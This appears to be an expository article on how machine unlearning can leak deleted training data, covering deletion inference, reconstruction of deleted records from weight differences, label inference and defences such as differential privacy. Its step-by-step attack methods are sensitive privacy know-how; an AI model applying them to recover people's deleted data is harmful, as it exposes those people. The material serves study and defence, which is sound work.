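# How machine unlearning can leak the data it deletes

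## What machine unlearning is and why a second version of the model matters

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer reflects some of its training data. Erasing a record from a database does not do this, because training has already used the record to make small adjustments to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Unlearning tries to undo those adjustments. It starts from the original model, which was trained on the unwanted records, and produces an unlearned model, which should behave as if it had never been trained on them. The unwanted records are called the deleted data, and the rest of the training set is called the retained data.

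The main reason to remove data from a trained model is legal. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people a right to erasure, or "right to be forgotten", which lets them ask an organisation to erase personal data it has collected and processed about them. Canada and California have comparable laws. In *Machine Unlearning*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024) interpret such laws as applying to trained models, so a company must remove the data's influence on the model as well as the stored copy. Other reasons for deletion are unrelated to privacy. Outdated records can make a model less accurate, and an attacker may have planted harmful examples in the training set. In *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) also mention removing copyrighted material.

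### Exact and approximate deletion

The surest way to unlearn a record is to discard the original model and train a new one on the retained data. If A is the training procedure, D the full training set and x the deleted record, the original model is A(D) and the new one is A(D \ x), where the backslash means "without". Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, call this the most legitimate way to unlearn, but retraining takes too much computation when the model is complex and the dataset is large.

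SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated") training reduces the retraining needed to delete a record. The developer splits the training data into shards, trains a sub-model on each, and combines the sub-models' predictions by majority vote or averaging. Each record is in only one shard, so deleting it requires retraining only one sub-model. With 100,000 records in 20 equal shards, the developer retrains on 4,999 records instead of 99,999. Full retraining and SISA are both forms of exact unlearning, in which every part of the resulting model comes from training without the deleted data, so that data has no influence on it.

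Approximate unlearning keeps the original weights and adjusts them, often with only a few updates, to imitate the result of retraining. In a language model, the simplest such update is gradient ascent, which shifts the weights to make the text to be forgotten less probable, the opposite of what ordinary training does. Imitating retraining is hard because, as Wang and colleagues point out, each step of training builds on the steps before it, so one record's contribution becomes tangled up with those of later records. Large deletions can also damage the model's other abilities, sometimes so severely that researchers call it "catastrophic unlearning".

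### What two versions give away

After either kind of unlearning, two versions of the model have existed, and the deleted data accounts for at least part of the difference between them. An example with a simple average shows why that matters.

Suppose an office publishes the average salary of its eleven employees, which is $52,000. One employee then asks to be left out of the figures, and the office publishes the average for the remaining ten, which is $50,000. Anyone with both averages can work out that the eleven salaries total $572,000 and the ten total $500,000, so hers is $72,000. Neither average reveals her salary on its own, because the first is compatible with almost any salary she might have and the second doesn't include hers.

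The office computed the second average correctly, and the result is exactly what it would have published had she never worked there, which is all exact unlearning requires. A better method of deletion would not have helped her, because the second average already contains none of her data and it was her request that exposed her. *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2019) raises the same doubt about real models, that deleting a person's data may leave it more exposed than before.

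Small changes to the example make the salary harder to work out. If two employees leave together, the averages reveal only the sum of their salaries. If the office rounds both averages to the nearest thousand, her salary could lie anywhere from $61,500 to $82,500. Training a model involves chance, so two runs on the same data give somewhat different weights, and an attacker has to separate the effect of the deletion from that noise. But the attacker can also compare the models' answers to any number of questions, and sometimes the weights themselves, which is far more to work with than a single average.

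This leak is separate from incomplete forgetting, in which the unlearned model alone still reveals the deleted data. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) used four approximate methods to make a small language model forget invented author biographies, then questioned it with manipulative prompts. As scored by an automated judge, the prompts drew out at least part of the answer in 72.8% to 84.3% of attempts, depending on the method, compared with 87.5% without unlearning. Yet three of the four methods had scored above 0.9 out of 1 on a standard test of forgetting.

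Better unlearning methods could fix incomplete forgetting, but they would not fix the leak that comes from comparing the model before and after a deletion. Reducing one problem can even worsen the other. If the record influenced the model, removing that influence changes the model and gives an attacker a difference to study, whereas a sham deletion that left every weight unchanged would not.

### Who can hold both versions

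An attacker does not need to break in if they obtained the original model, or its answers, before the deletion. An ordinary user of an online service can collect those answers. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who queries the original model while it is running, stores the results, and queries the service again after the model has been replaced. Such a user has black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs, but cannot see the weights. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, may output confidence scores (the probability it gives each category) or only the name of the most probable category. A language model usually outputs text, sometimes with the probabilities of individual words. Once the service has replaced the original model, the user can no longer query it, so they can compare the new model's answers only with those they saved.

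Anyone who downloaded a model with open weights is better placed. The developer can publish an unlearned version but cannot recall the copies already on other people's machines. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues describe the same problem with the predictive keyboards on phones, where some people are slow to install the new version and others may have copied the old one. A person with both files has white-box access to both versions. They can subtract one set of weights from the other, and can also question the original model as often as they like, long after the deletion. (Liu and colleagues use "white-box" more strictly, for an attacker who also knows the training data and the algorithms.)

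A hosting company may be in the same position. The company that runs a model for customers can be separate from the one that trained it, and it handles the weights of each version in turn. It may have no access to the training data, so a deletion could reveal something about that data that the host had no other way of learning.

People with access to stored snapshots, such as a developer's own staff, contractors or auditors, also see full sets of weights. An auditor may need a snapshot from before a deletion to compare with the current model and check whether the deletion worked. Developers also keep snapshots so they can restore an earlier version. Some attackers send deletion requests designed to damage a model, and Liu and colleagues list restoring the earlier version among the remedies. However, that stored version is also one of the two models a comparison attack requires.

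### What an attacker can try to find out

Attacks on training data differ in how much the attacker knows at the start. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The answer can be sensitive even if it reveals nothing new about the record's contents. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals that they have the disease. An attacker with access to both the original model and the unlearned one can ask the narrower question of whether the record was in the training data of the first but not the second.

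A reconstruction attack aims higher. The attacker does not have the record and tries to recover its contents, as with the salary above.

Researchers often measure the success of membership inference by AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the attack gives a higher score to a randomly chosen deleted record than to a randomly chosen record that was never in the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the attack separates the two groups perfectly.

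The best-known formal protection against either kind of attack is differential privacy. The developer adds calibrated random noise during training, so that no single record can change the probability of any outcome by more than a fixed factor. In symbols, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible resulting models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S].

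The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, at ε = 1 it is about 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000, so the guarantee is very weak. A common variant also allows a small probability, δ, that the bound fails.

Differential privacy can limit what an attacker learns by comparing the two versions of a model, which exact unlearning cannot do. Suppose a developer trains the original model with differential privacy, which adds noise during training, and later retrains from scratch without one record. The unlearned model carries no information about the record, and including the record multiplied the probability of getting that original model by at most e^ε. Seeing both versions can therefore multiply an attacker's odds that the record was in the original training data by at most e^ε. The guarantee weakens as more records are deleted, because the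 bound on ε rises in proportion to their number. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues add that if the noise hides a whole batch of data, the model cannot have gained much from that batch. In their experiments, a model needed a large ε to benefit from the extra data, and they conclude that differential privacy is in practice more a useful obstacle to the attack than a strong formal guarantee.

### Earlier work on successive versions

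Researchers first studied attacks that compare model versions in settings where developers were mostly adding data. In *Updates-Leak*, Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers that are updated with new examples. Their attacker has black-box access, sends the same 100 inputs to the model before and after an update, and subtracts one set of confidence scores from the other. The attacker then feeds the difference to a neural network that they have trained on thousands of simulated updates to their own model. When the update was a single image from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the attack identified the image's category 96% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. On handwritten digits, its accuracy was 68%. The attack could also roughly reconstruct the added image, though Chen and colleagues, two of whom had worked on *Updates-Leak*, later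 judged that the reconstructions did not look very close to the originals.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues did something similar for language models, and they had deletion explicitly in mind. Their attacker looks for text that one version finds more probable than the other. For a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) t₁ … tₙ they define a differential score,

DS = Σᵢ [M′(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) − M(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)],

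where M′ is the version whose training data included the extra text and M the version without it. Each term is the gain in probability for one token, given the tokens before it. Trying every possible sequence would take far too long, so the attacker builds sequences one token at a time and keeps only the highest-scoring candidates at each step.

In one test, the researchers trained a model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it on the same comments plus 25,000 tokens from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics. Starting from the word "Turkey", a search comparing the two models returned "Turkey searched an American plane" as its second result. The phrase occurs six times in the newsgroup messages and never in the Reddit comments. When the same search used only the updated model, the phrase was not among the first 10,000 results. The updated model had learned the phrase,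 but an attacker needed the other version to find it. Deletion reverses the order of events, so the original model takes the place of M′ and the unlearned model takes the place of M.

Chen and colleagues then made the first study of this leak in unlearning, and others followed. In their survey of that work, Liu and colleagues divide the leaks specific to unlearning into two groups. Leakage from model discrepancy comes from differences between the original and the unlearned model, as in the salary example. Leakage from knowledge dependency comes from links between the model and something outside it. A person might send a series of deletion requests, choosing each one based on what the earlier ones revealed. Or an unlearning algorithm might save time by storing partial results from earlier training, and those results might reveal deleted data over several releases. Liu and colleagues also include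 in this group an attack that alters the numerical form of a prompt until an unlearned language model outputs information it was meant to forget. That attack needs only the unlearned model, so it is a case of incomplete forgetting.

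## Inferring that a record was deleted from a classifier

Chen and colleagues designed an attack to infer whether a developer deleted a particular record from a classifier's training data. The attacker already has the record and needs confidence scores for it from both the original model and the unlearned one.

The attacker must therefore have queried the original model with that record before the deletion, or have kept a copy of the model to query later. Someone who becomes interested in a person only after the deletion needs such a copy, or scores they had already saved for many people's records, including that person's.

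### How the attack works

The attacker queries both versions with the record, combines the two sets of confidence scores, and feeds the result to an attack classifier, a small model that estimates whether the developer deleted the record.

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to label photographs as foxes, dogs or cats, then removes one fox photograph from the training data and retrains. The table gives invented scores for that photograph and for two others that were never in the training data.

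| Fox photograph | Original model (fox, dog, cat) | Unlearned model (fox, dog, cat) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.80, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.25, −0.18, −0.07 |
| Never used, clear | 0.80, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.79, 0.13, 0.08 | 0.01, −0.01, 0.00 |
| Never used, blurred | 0.56, 0.29, 0.15 | 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.01, −0.01, 0.00 |

An attacker needs both versions of the model to identify the deleted photograph, because only the change in its scores makes it stand out. The original model gives it the same scores as the clear photograph, and the unlearned model gives it the same scores as the blurred one.

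The attacker can join the two lists into one list of six numbers, or subtract one from the other to get three. They can also combine the three differences into one distance (the square root of the sum of their squares), which is 0.32 for the deleted photograph and 0.01 for the others. Before joining or subtracting, it helps to sort the original model's scores from highest to lowest and put the unlearned model's scores in the same class order. The attack classifier can then learn one pattern, a fall in the top score, instead of a separate pattern for each of foxes, dogs and cats. In the tests, joined lists worked better on overfitted models, which are much more accurate on their training data than on new data. Differences worked better on models that generalise well, which are about equally accurate on both.

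To train the attack classifier, the attacker needs examples of deletions with known answers. They get these from shadow models, which are imitations of the target that they build from their own data:

1. Set aside part of the data, and train a shadow original model on records from the rest.
2. Delete one record and retrain, which gives a shadow unlearned model. Repeat this for many different records.
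3. Query each pair of shadow models with the record that separates them, and label the combined scores "deleted".
4. Query the same pairs with records from the part set aside, and label those scores "never used".
5. Train the attack classifier to tell the two labels apart.

Chen and colleagues trained 20 shadow original models on 5,000 records each and made 100 deletions from each one, but the results hardly improved beyond five shadow original models or 1,000 records per model.

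### Where the attack succeeds and fails

In the main experiments, the researchers deleted one record at a time and retrained the model from scratch. They compared their attack with ordinary membership inference, which uses only the original model. Adult is a set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and Insta-NY describes New York locations by when Instagram users checked in there. MNIST contains handwritten digits. DenseNet and ResNet50 are large image networks.

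| Data and model | Accuracy on training / new data | AUC with both versions | AUC with original model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | 85.3% / 83.4% | 0.882 | 0.497 |
| Adult, small neural network | 76.7% / 76.3% | 0.506 | 0.503 |
| Insta-NY, logistic regression | 50.8% / 43.9% | 0.983 | 0.490 |
| Insta-NY, small neural network | 73.8% / 48.3% | 0.619 | 0.553 |
| MNIST, small image network | 95.4% / 95.1% | 0.511 | 0.496 |
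| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 94.2% / 47.7% | 0.881 | 0.630 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 97.5% / 59.2% | 0.719 | 0.548 |

The decision tree trained on the Adult dataset is almost as accurate on new people as on those in its training data. Ordinary membership inference fails against it because that attack looks for records on which the model is unusually confident, and here members and non-members get similar scores. An attacker with both the original model and the one trained without the deleted record can compare the two models' scores for the same record, so it no longer matters that some records are easier to classify than others. Even a small change reveals the deletion if it is larger than the changes in other records' scores.

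Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, proved that the deleted record's score tends to move in a predictable direction. Training tries to minimise a model's loss, a measure of its error. Let ℓ(h, e) be the loss of the original model h on the deleted record e, let L(h) be its total loss on the retained data, and let h′ be the unlearned model. If training always finds the minimum, h has the lowest possible total on all the data, so

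L(h) + ℓ(h, e) ≤ L(h′) + ℓ(h′, e).

The unlearned model has the lowest possible total on the retained data, so L(h′) ≤ L(h). Together these give

ℓ(h′, e) − ℓ(h, e) ≥ L(h) − L(h′) ≥ 0.

The loss on the deleted record therefore cannot fall, and it rises by at least as much as the total loss on the retained data falls. This holds however well the model generalises, but it assumes that training reaches the minimum loss, which neural network training only approximates.

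Gao and colleagues also defined deletion inference formally as a game. A challenger draws a dataset, picks two of its records at random and shows them to the attacker. The challenger trains a model on the dataset and lets the attacker query it, then tosses a fair coin to decide which of the two records to delete. After the deletion, the attacker can query only the new model, and wins by correctly guessing which record was deleted. A system is ρ-insecure if some efficient attacker wins with probability at least ρ; random guessing wins with probability 1/2. Gao and colleagues' attacker uses no shadow models and picks the record whose loss rose more. On four small classification datasets, it won every game against decision trees and 69% to 88% of games against logistic regression. Against a small neural network trained on wine data, it won only 54%.

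Chen and colleagues' attack also performed poorly on small neural networks in several tests. They attribute the weak result on MNIST to a lack of overfitting, but the attack works on the decision tree trained on Adult, which hardly overfits either. Noise from retraining is probably part of the explanation. A neural network starts from random weights, so retraining shifts every record's scores a little, which can hide the effect of one deletion. Logistic regression has less of this noise because it reaches nearly the same weights wherever it starts. In a decision tree, Chen and colleagues suggest, removing one record can change the branches. DenseNet also starts from random weights, but it memorises its training images so strongly that a deletion is still detectable.

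The attacker's data does not have to match the developer's. With shadow models trained on New York check-ins, the attack on logistic regression had an AUC of 0.986 when the target model was also trained on New York data and 0.982 when it was trained on Los Angeles data.

### SISA, group deletions and additions

Chen and colleagues found that their attack was weaker against SISA, which retrains only the sub-model trained on the deleted record. They averaged the scores of five sub-models, so a change in one sub-model's score moved the published score by only a fifth as much. They took this as a reason to use SISA.

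In later tests, SISA did not protect an image network against either of two attacks. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) introduced an attack that sorts records into deleted, retained and never used. It needs only the score that each version of the model gives the record's true class. A high sum of the two scores suggests that the record was in the training data, and a large difference suggests that the developer deleted it. Against a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the attack sorted 80.0% of records correctly after full retraining and 82.3% after SISA, where guessing would get a third. The accuracy of Chen and colleagues' attack, adapted to the same task, rose from 62.1% to 78.4%.

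Deleting records in groups makes each one harder to identify, because the change in the model combines the effects of all the deletions. For logistic regression on Insta-NY, the attack's AUC fell from 0.972 for a single deletion to 0.842 when ten of the 5,000 training records (0.2%) were deleted together. An attacker who misses some versions of the model between two queries faces the same difficulty, because the two versions they compare differ by several deletions.

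Chen and colleagues also replaced ten deleted records with ten new ones, and report an AUC of 0.940. They do not explain why this is higher than the 0.842 for deleting ten records without adding any, so the result shows only that additions did not stop the attack. Fu and colleagues found the opposite trend for group size. Their attack improved as the deleted share grew from 0.1% to 40% of the training data, and they suggest that larger deletions change the model's predictions more. A developer therefore cannot count on batching requests to hide the deletions.

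### Defences and their costs

Chen and colleagues tested four defences. On logistic regression trained on Insta-NY, where the undefended AUC was about 0.97, the results were:

- **Publishing only the highest scores** barely helped. Even with just the top score, the AUC was about 0.95. The attacker spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other classes, and the top score carries most of the signal anyway.
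- **Publishing only the predicted label** reduced the AUC to about 0.55. In the invented example, both versions label the deleted photograph "fox", so the attacker sees no change.
- **Temperature scaling** reduced it to between 0.61 and 0.65. The developer divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before converting them into probabilities, which makes the scores less extreme. This works only for models whose last step is that conversion.
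- **Differential privacy** reduced it to about 0.5, both at ε = 4.64 and at ε = 0.7.

Even if a classifier outputs only labels, an attacker may be able to estimate the hidden scores by querying many slightly altered copies of a record and counting how often the label changes. Chen and colleagues mention this kind of attack but did not test it. They tested differential privacy only on logistic regression, and they warn that it lowers accuracy but do not measure by how much.

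Fu and colleagues measured the downside using their three-way attack on a small image network trained on CIFAR-10. They also tried dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training to reduce overfitting.

| Defence | Records the attacker identifies correctly | Classifier's accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 68.0% |
| Label only | 53.3% | 68.0% |
| Dropout | 43.9% | 63.2% |
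| Differential privacy, ε = 5 | 34.6% | 49.8% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Releasing only labels protected this network much less than it had protected logistic regression. The network classified every training image correctly but only 68% of new ones, so deleting an image often changed the label the network gave it. Differential privacy made the attack little better than guessing, but lowered classification accuracy by 18 to 21 percentage points. Fu and colleagues consider dropout the best compromise, although it doesn't formally guarantee privacy.

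### What differential privacy guarantees across two versions

Gao and colleagues object to Chen and colleagues' tests because a defence that stops one attack may fail against another. Differential privacy limits every attack, and its e^ε bound for a deleted record comes from comparing two possible histories.

In one history, the developer trains on a dataset D that includes record x, deletes x and retrains. In the other, x was never there, and the developer trains twice on D \ x. The probability of obtaining a particular original model m₁ and a particular second model m₂ is

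- with x, then without it: Pr[A(D) = m₁] × Pr[A(D \ x) = m₂]
- without x both times: Pr[A(D \ x) = m₁] × Pr[A(D \ x) = m₂]

The second factor is the same in both lines, so dividing one by the other cancels it. This leaves only the ratio for the original model, which differential privacy limits to e^ε.

A retained record affects both versions. Removing it from the history changes the probability of each version by a factor of at most e^ε, so the bound for the pair is e^(2ε). If an attacker starts with even odds that a record was in the training data, then at ε = 1, seeing both versions can raise their confidence to at most 73% for the deleted record and 88% for a retained one. Actual leakage may be much lower. If the developer processes k deletions one at a time, a record that stays throughout affects k + 1 models, and its bound is e^((k + 1)ε).

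The derivation requires the second training run to use fresh randomness. If the office in the salary example added the same random noise to both published totals, subtracting one from the other would cancel the noise and reveal the employee's salary exactly. Approximate unlearning that uses the deleted record again, as gradient ascent does, needs a separate analysis.

The deletion request must also not depend on what the original model revealed. This may be unrealistic, because people may ask for deletion after seeing what a published model shows about them, as *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) gives a small example in which the "model" is just the sum of the data. The dataset is either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number leaves, and otherwise everyone with a positive number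 leaves. The new sum is 2 in the first case and −2 in the second, so someone who knows how people react can tell from the new sum alone whether the deleted data included −1 or 1. This happens even though the model was perfectly retrained on the remaining data, because who left depended on the deleted values. Chourasia and Shah show that differential privacy for the records still in the dataset can restore a deletion guarantee, because it limits what people can learn from a model before they decide to leave.

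In *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026) argue that any guarantee should cover the whole sequence of published outputs. They treat adding a record and deleting it as two operations, so a record that undergoes both gets a weaker guarantee than a record that undergoes only one. Their ε applies to the entire sequence, not one training run, so it is not directly comparable with the ε above.

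A developer could also avoid publishing a second version, so that an attacker has nothing to compare. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, propose that after a deletion, a system should not depend on the person's data except through effects the data has already had on others. They show that a developer can approximately meet this standard by training once with differential privacy, discarding the dataset and ignoring later deletion requests. They do not claim that this would satisfy any particular privacy law.

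### Records that stay in the training data

Because the bound is weaker for retained records, deleting one person's data might expose other people's. Chen and colleagues tested this on Insta-NY by deleting a single record and trying to identify the retained ones. Using both versions of a model helped slightly, but the AUC stayed below 0.6 for every model.

*Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) got much stronger results with larger deletions. The attacker is a user who asks for the deletion of 5% of the training data and then tries to identify retained records. Here the useful sign is that a record's scores stay stable, because an overfitted network has memorised the retained records and stays confident about them after retraining, while its scores for unfamiliar records shift more.

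For each record, the attacker computes Δ, the unlearned model's score for the correct class minus the original model's score. Since Δ lies between −1 and 1, they stretch it with the formula

φ(Δ) = log((1 + Δ) / (1 − Δ)),

which can take any value and so suits a normal distribution. Using shadow models, they fit one normal distribution to the values for retained records and another to those for records never used. They then judge a new record to be retained if its value is more probable under the first distribution than under the second.

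Xue and colleagues tested the attack on equal numbers of retained and unseen images, so random guessing would be right half the time. They used two network designs on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

| Data and network | Both versions | Original model only | Unlearned model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ALLCNN | 91.4% | 82.2% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 93.9% | 84.2% | 85.8% |
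| SVHN, ALLCNN | 82.2% | 68.7% | 69.6% |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | 82.1% | 70.0% | 70.2% |

Using both versions together improved the attack by 8 to 13 percentage points over using the better single version. Deletion may not account for all of that gain. Two networks trained separately on identical data would also tend to agree on images they had memorised and differ on unfamiliar ones, and the experiments do not separate this effect from that of the deletion. The conditions also favoured the attacker, since every original network classified its training data perfectly and the experiments deleted 5% of the dataset, a share few users could request. The attack still worked well with 2.5% deleted.

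Fu and colleagues found that retained records can become easier to identify even when an attack uses only one version of the model. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary membership attack recognised 82% of retained records when run on the original model and more than 90% when run on a retrained one. Their own attack, which uses both versions, recognised about 96%. These figures count only retained records, so they do not measure how often the attacks mistook unseen records for retained ones.

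Differential privacy reduced the accuracy of Xue and colleagues' attack to between 49% and 54%, but it cut the classifiers' accuracy by 33% to 43%. On SVHN, stopping training after 10 passes through the data instead of 200 lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only about five percentage points, and the attack was right 63% to 68% of the time. On CIFAR-10, early stopping lowered the classifiers' accuracy by about 20 points, and the attack was still right 81% to 82% of the time.

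## Reconstructing deleted records and images from changes in the weights

An attacker who has a model's weights from before and after a deletion can sometimes recover the deleted record without ever having seen it. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) showed this for linear regression, one of the simplest models in use, in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*. Their attacker also has some public records from the same population, but none of the training data. The developer deletes one record and retrains the model in full, so the unlearning is exact.

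### Solving for a record deleted from a linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each feature of a record by a weight and adding up the results. Let x be the deleted record's list of features, y its true value, b⁺ the weights before unlearning and b⁻ the weights after unlearning. The last feature is always 1, so its weight acts as the intercept.

Training chooses the weights with the smallest total squared error. At that minimum the weights satisfy a set of linear equations, called the normal equations:

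C b⁺ = v.

Here C is a matrix that holds, for each pair of features, the sum of their products over all training records, including the deleted one. The list v adds up each record's features multiplied by its true value. Deleting the record takes its share out of both:

(C − x xᵀ) b⁻ = v − y x,

where x xᵀ is the matrix of products for that record alone. Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

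C(b⁺ − b⁻) = (y − x·b⁻) x.

The term x·b⁻ is the unlearned model's prediction for the deleted record, so the bracket is a single number, the error of that prediction. The right-hand side is therefore the record's features multiplied by this unknown number. Because the last feature is 1, the last entry equals the unknown number, and dividing every entry by it recovers the features. The method fails only if the unlearned model predicts the record perfectly, in which case the deletion does not change the weights.

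Suppose a developer fits a line to the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 7), then deletes (3, 7) and refits. The slope and intercept go from (2.2, −0.8) to (1, 0), a difference of (1.2, −0.8). The matrix C is [[14, 6], [6, 4]], where 14 is the sum of the squared horizontal positions, 6 is the sum of the positions and 4 is the number of points. Multiplying C by the difference gives

14 × 1.2 + 6 × (−0.8) = 12 and 6 × 1.2 + 4 × (−0.8) = 4.

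Dividing 12 by 4 gives the deleted point's horizontal position, 3. The new line predicts a height of 3 there, and the error is 4, so the true height was 7.

A real attacker cannot compute C, which depends on the private training data, but can estimate it from public records, because two large samples from the same population have similar average products. The public sample doesn't have to be the same size as the training set to recover the features. If it were half as large, the entries of C would be about half as big, and the calculation would give (6, 2) instead of (12, 4), which still puts the point at 3. To recover y as well, the attacker must know the number of training records to correct the scale.

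### Other models with a single best solution

With other loss functions there is no exact formula, but a similar relationship holds approximately. A record's gradient describes how its loss changes as each weight changes. At the original model's minimum, the gradients of all the training records add up to zero. Taking one record away upsets that balance, and retraining moves the weights until the remaining gradients cancel again. How far they move depends on the curvature of the loss, which a matrix called the Hessian (H) describes. If g is the deleted record's gradient, then

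H(b⁺ − b⁻) ≈ −g.

The attacker estimates H from public data, as with C. In a linear classifier, g contains multiples of the record's features and also reveals its label. The gradient for each class's intercept is the model's probability for that class, minus 1 if the class is the true one. If the original model gave a deleted photograph of a dog probabilities of 0.7 for fox, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for cat, the intercept gradients would be 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, and the negative value would identify the label as dog.

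The attack also works if a fixed, known function transforms the input before it reaches the linear model, as when a developer trains only the last layer of an existing network. The attacker first recovers the transformed record, then searches for an input that produces it.

Bertran and colleagues tested the attack on census income data from New York, California and Texas, deleting each training record in turn and retraining. For regularised linear regression, which adds a penalty for large weights, the reconstructions were nearly perfect. By contrast, a leading membership inference attack that used only one version of the model did little better than guessing on linear models trained on this data. The regressions explained only 28% to 31% of the variation in income, so they were not accurate enough to have memorised anyone. For classifiers that predict income level, the reconstructions were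 less exact, but many were still very close to the original records.

The researchers also deleted images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The reconstructions resembled the deleted images more closely than did the public images whose predictions changed most after the deletion. The classifiers were weak compared with deep networks, reaching at most about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

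### Searching for an image that fits the change

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, attacked neural networks. Their attacker is a hosting company that receives both sets of weights and has no training data, public or private. It treats the difference between the weights, Δ, as an estimate of the deleted image's gradient. Starting from an arbitrary image x′, it computes the gradient g(x′) that this image would produce in the original model, then adjusts the pixels to minimise

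−cos(g(x′), Δ) + α TV(x′).

The first term rewards a gradient that points in the same direction as Δ, whatever its length. The second term, weighted by α, discourages speckled images by penalising total variation (TV), which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. Researchers had developed this kind of search to attack federated learning, in which participants train a shared model by sending gradients instead of their data.

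In the main tests, the developer fine-tuned a pre-trained network on private images and then deleted one of them. After approximate unlearning, the search recovered images with a recognisable main object from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 (larger photographs in ten categories). The unlearning method suited the attack because it adds a scaled copy of the deleted image's gradient back to the weights. When the developer deleted 128 images at once, only some of the reconstructions were recognisable.

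After exact unlearning, the search recovered clear images only when the private training set was tiny. With eight training images, some objects, including a deer, were recognisable. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such small sets may not be practical.

Exact unlearning exposed deleted records in linear models, but in deep networks retraining noise mostly hid them. This noise also makes deletions from neural networks harder to infer. A regularised linear model has one best set of weights, so the difference between the versions before and after unlearning comes only from the deletion. Retraining a deep network changes its weights even when nothing is deleted, which accounts for much of the difference. When there are only eight training images, deleting one can change the weights enough to stand out from the noise.

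Hu and colleagues' search also doesn't correct for curvature. In the example with four points, using the weight change (1.2, −0.8) without C would put the deleted point at −1.5 instead of 3. An attacker doesn't need the correction when unlearning is a single gradient step, because the weight change is then already a gradient.

In a later benchmark, *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reran the image attack on a small convolutional network and found much more leakage after retraining. They scored the reconstructed images by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two images match apart from overall scale. The attack scored 0.892 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.656 for a baseline that used only the original model, and 0.897 on chest X-rays, compared with 0.499. These results are hard to reconcile with Hu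 and colleagues' failures after exact unlearning. A very small training set could explain the difference, but the benchmark's main text doesn't give the size. Another attack in the benchmark scored 0.970 on CIFAR-10 using only confidence scores, though it required similar images.

### Inferring the label from confidence scores

Hu and colleagues also designed an attack for ordinary users, who see a model's confidence scores but not its weights. It infers which class the deleted images belonged to, but does not reconstruct the images.

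Before the deletion, the user creates ten probe images for each class. Each probe starts as random noise, and the user changes it through repeated queries until the original model assigns it to that class with more than 99.9% confidence. After the deletion, the user sends the same probes to the unlearned model. The class whose probes lose the most confidence is probably the label of the deleted data, because the model now has less evidence about that class.

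The test used a network fine-tuned on 512 STL-10 images, about 50 per class. The table shows how often the attack identified the correct class among the ten.

| Share of the class deleted | After approximate unlearning | After exact unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (5 images) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Guessing would score 0.1. Each figure comes from only ten trials, one per class, so 0.3 means three correct answers. With five probes per class instead of ten, the score for a 10% deletion after exact unlearning fell to 0.1. If a developer removes a whole class, an attacker may not need the original model. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, inferred the missing class from the unlearned model alone.

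### Obscuring the change in the weights

Hu and colleagues tried three ways of altering a CIFAR-10 model after approximate unlearning: adding random noise to the unlearning update, pruning the model by deleting its least important weights, and fine-tuning it on 100 additional images. They measured the damage to the reconstruction with LPIPS, a score of how different two images look to people. A higher score means better protection, and they treated 0.5 as the point where a reconstruction becomes blurred.

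| Defence | LPIPS | Accuracy relative to the undefended unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, level 0.005 | 0.49 | 93% |
| Pruning 80% of weights | 0.48 | 83% |
| Pruning 90% of weights | 0.56 | 59% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.001 | 0.50 | 117% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.005 | 0.56 | 106% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 0.57 | 71% |

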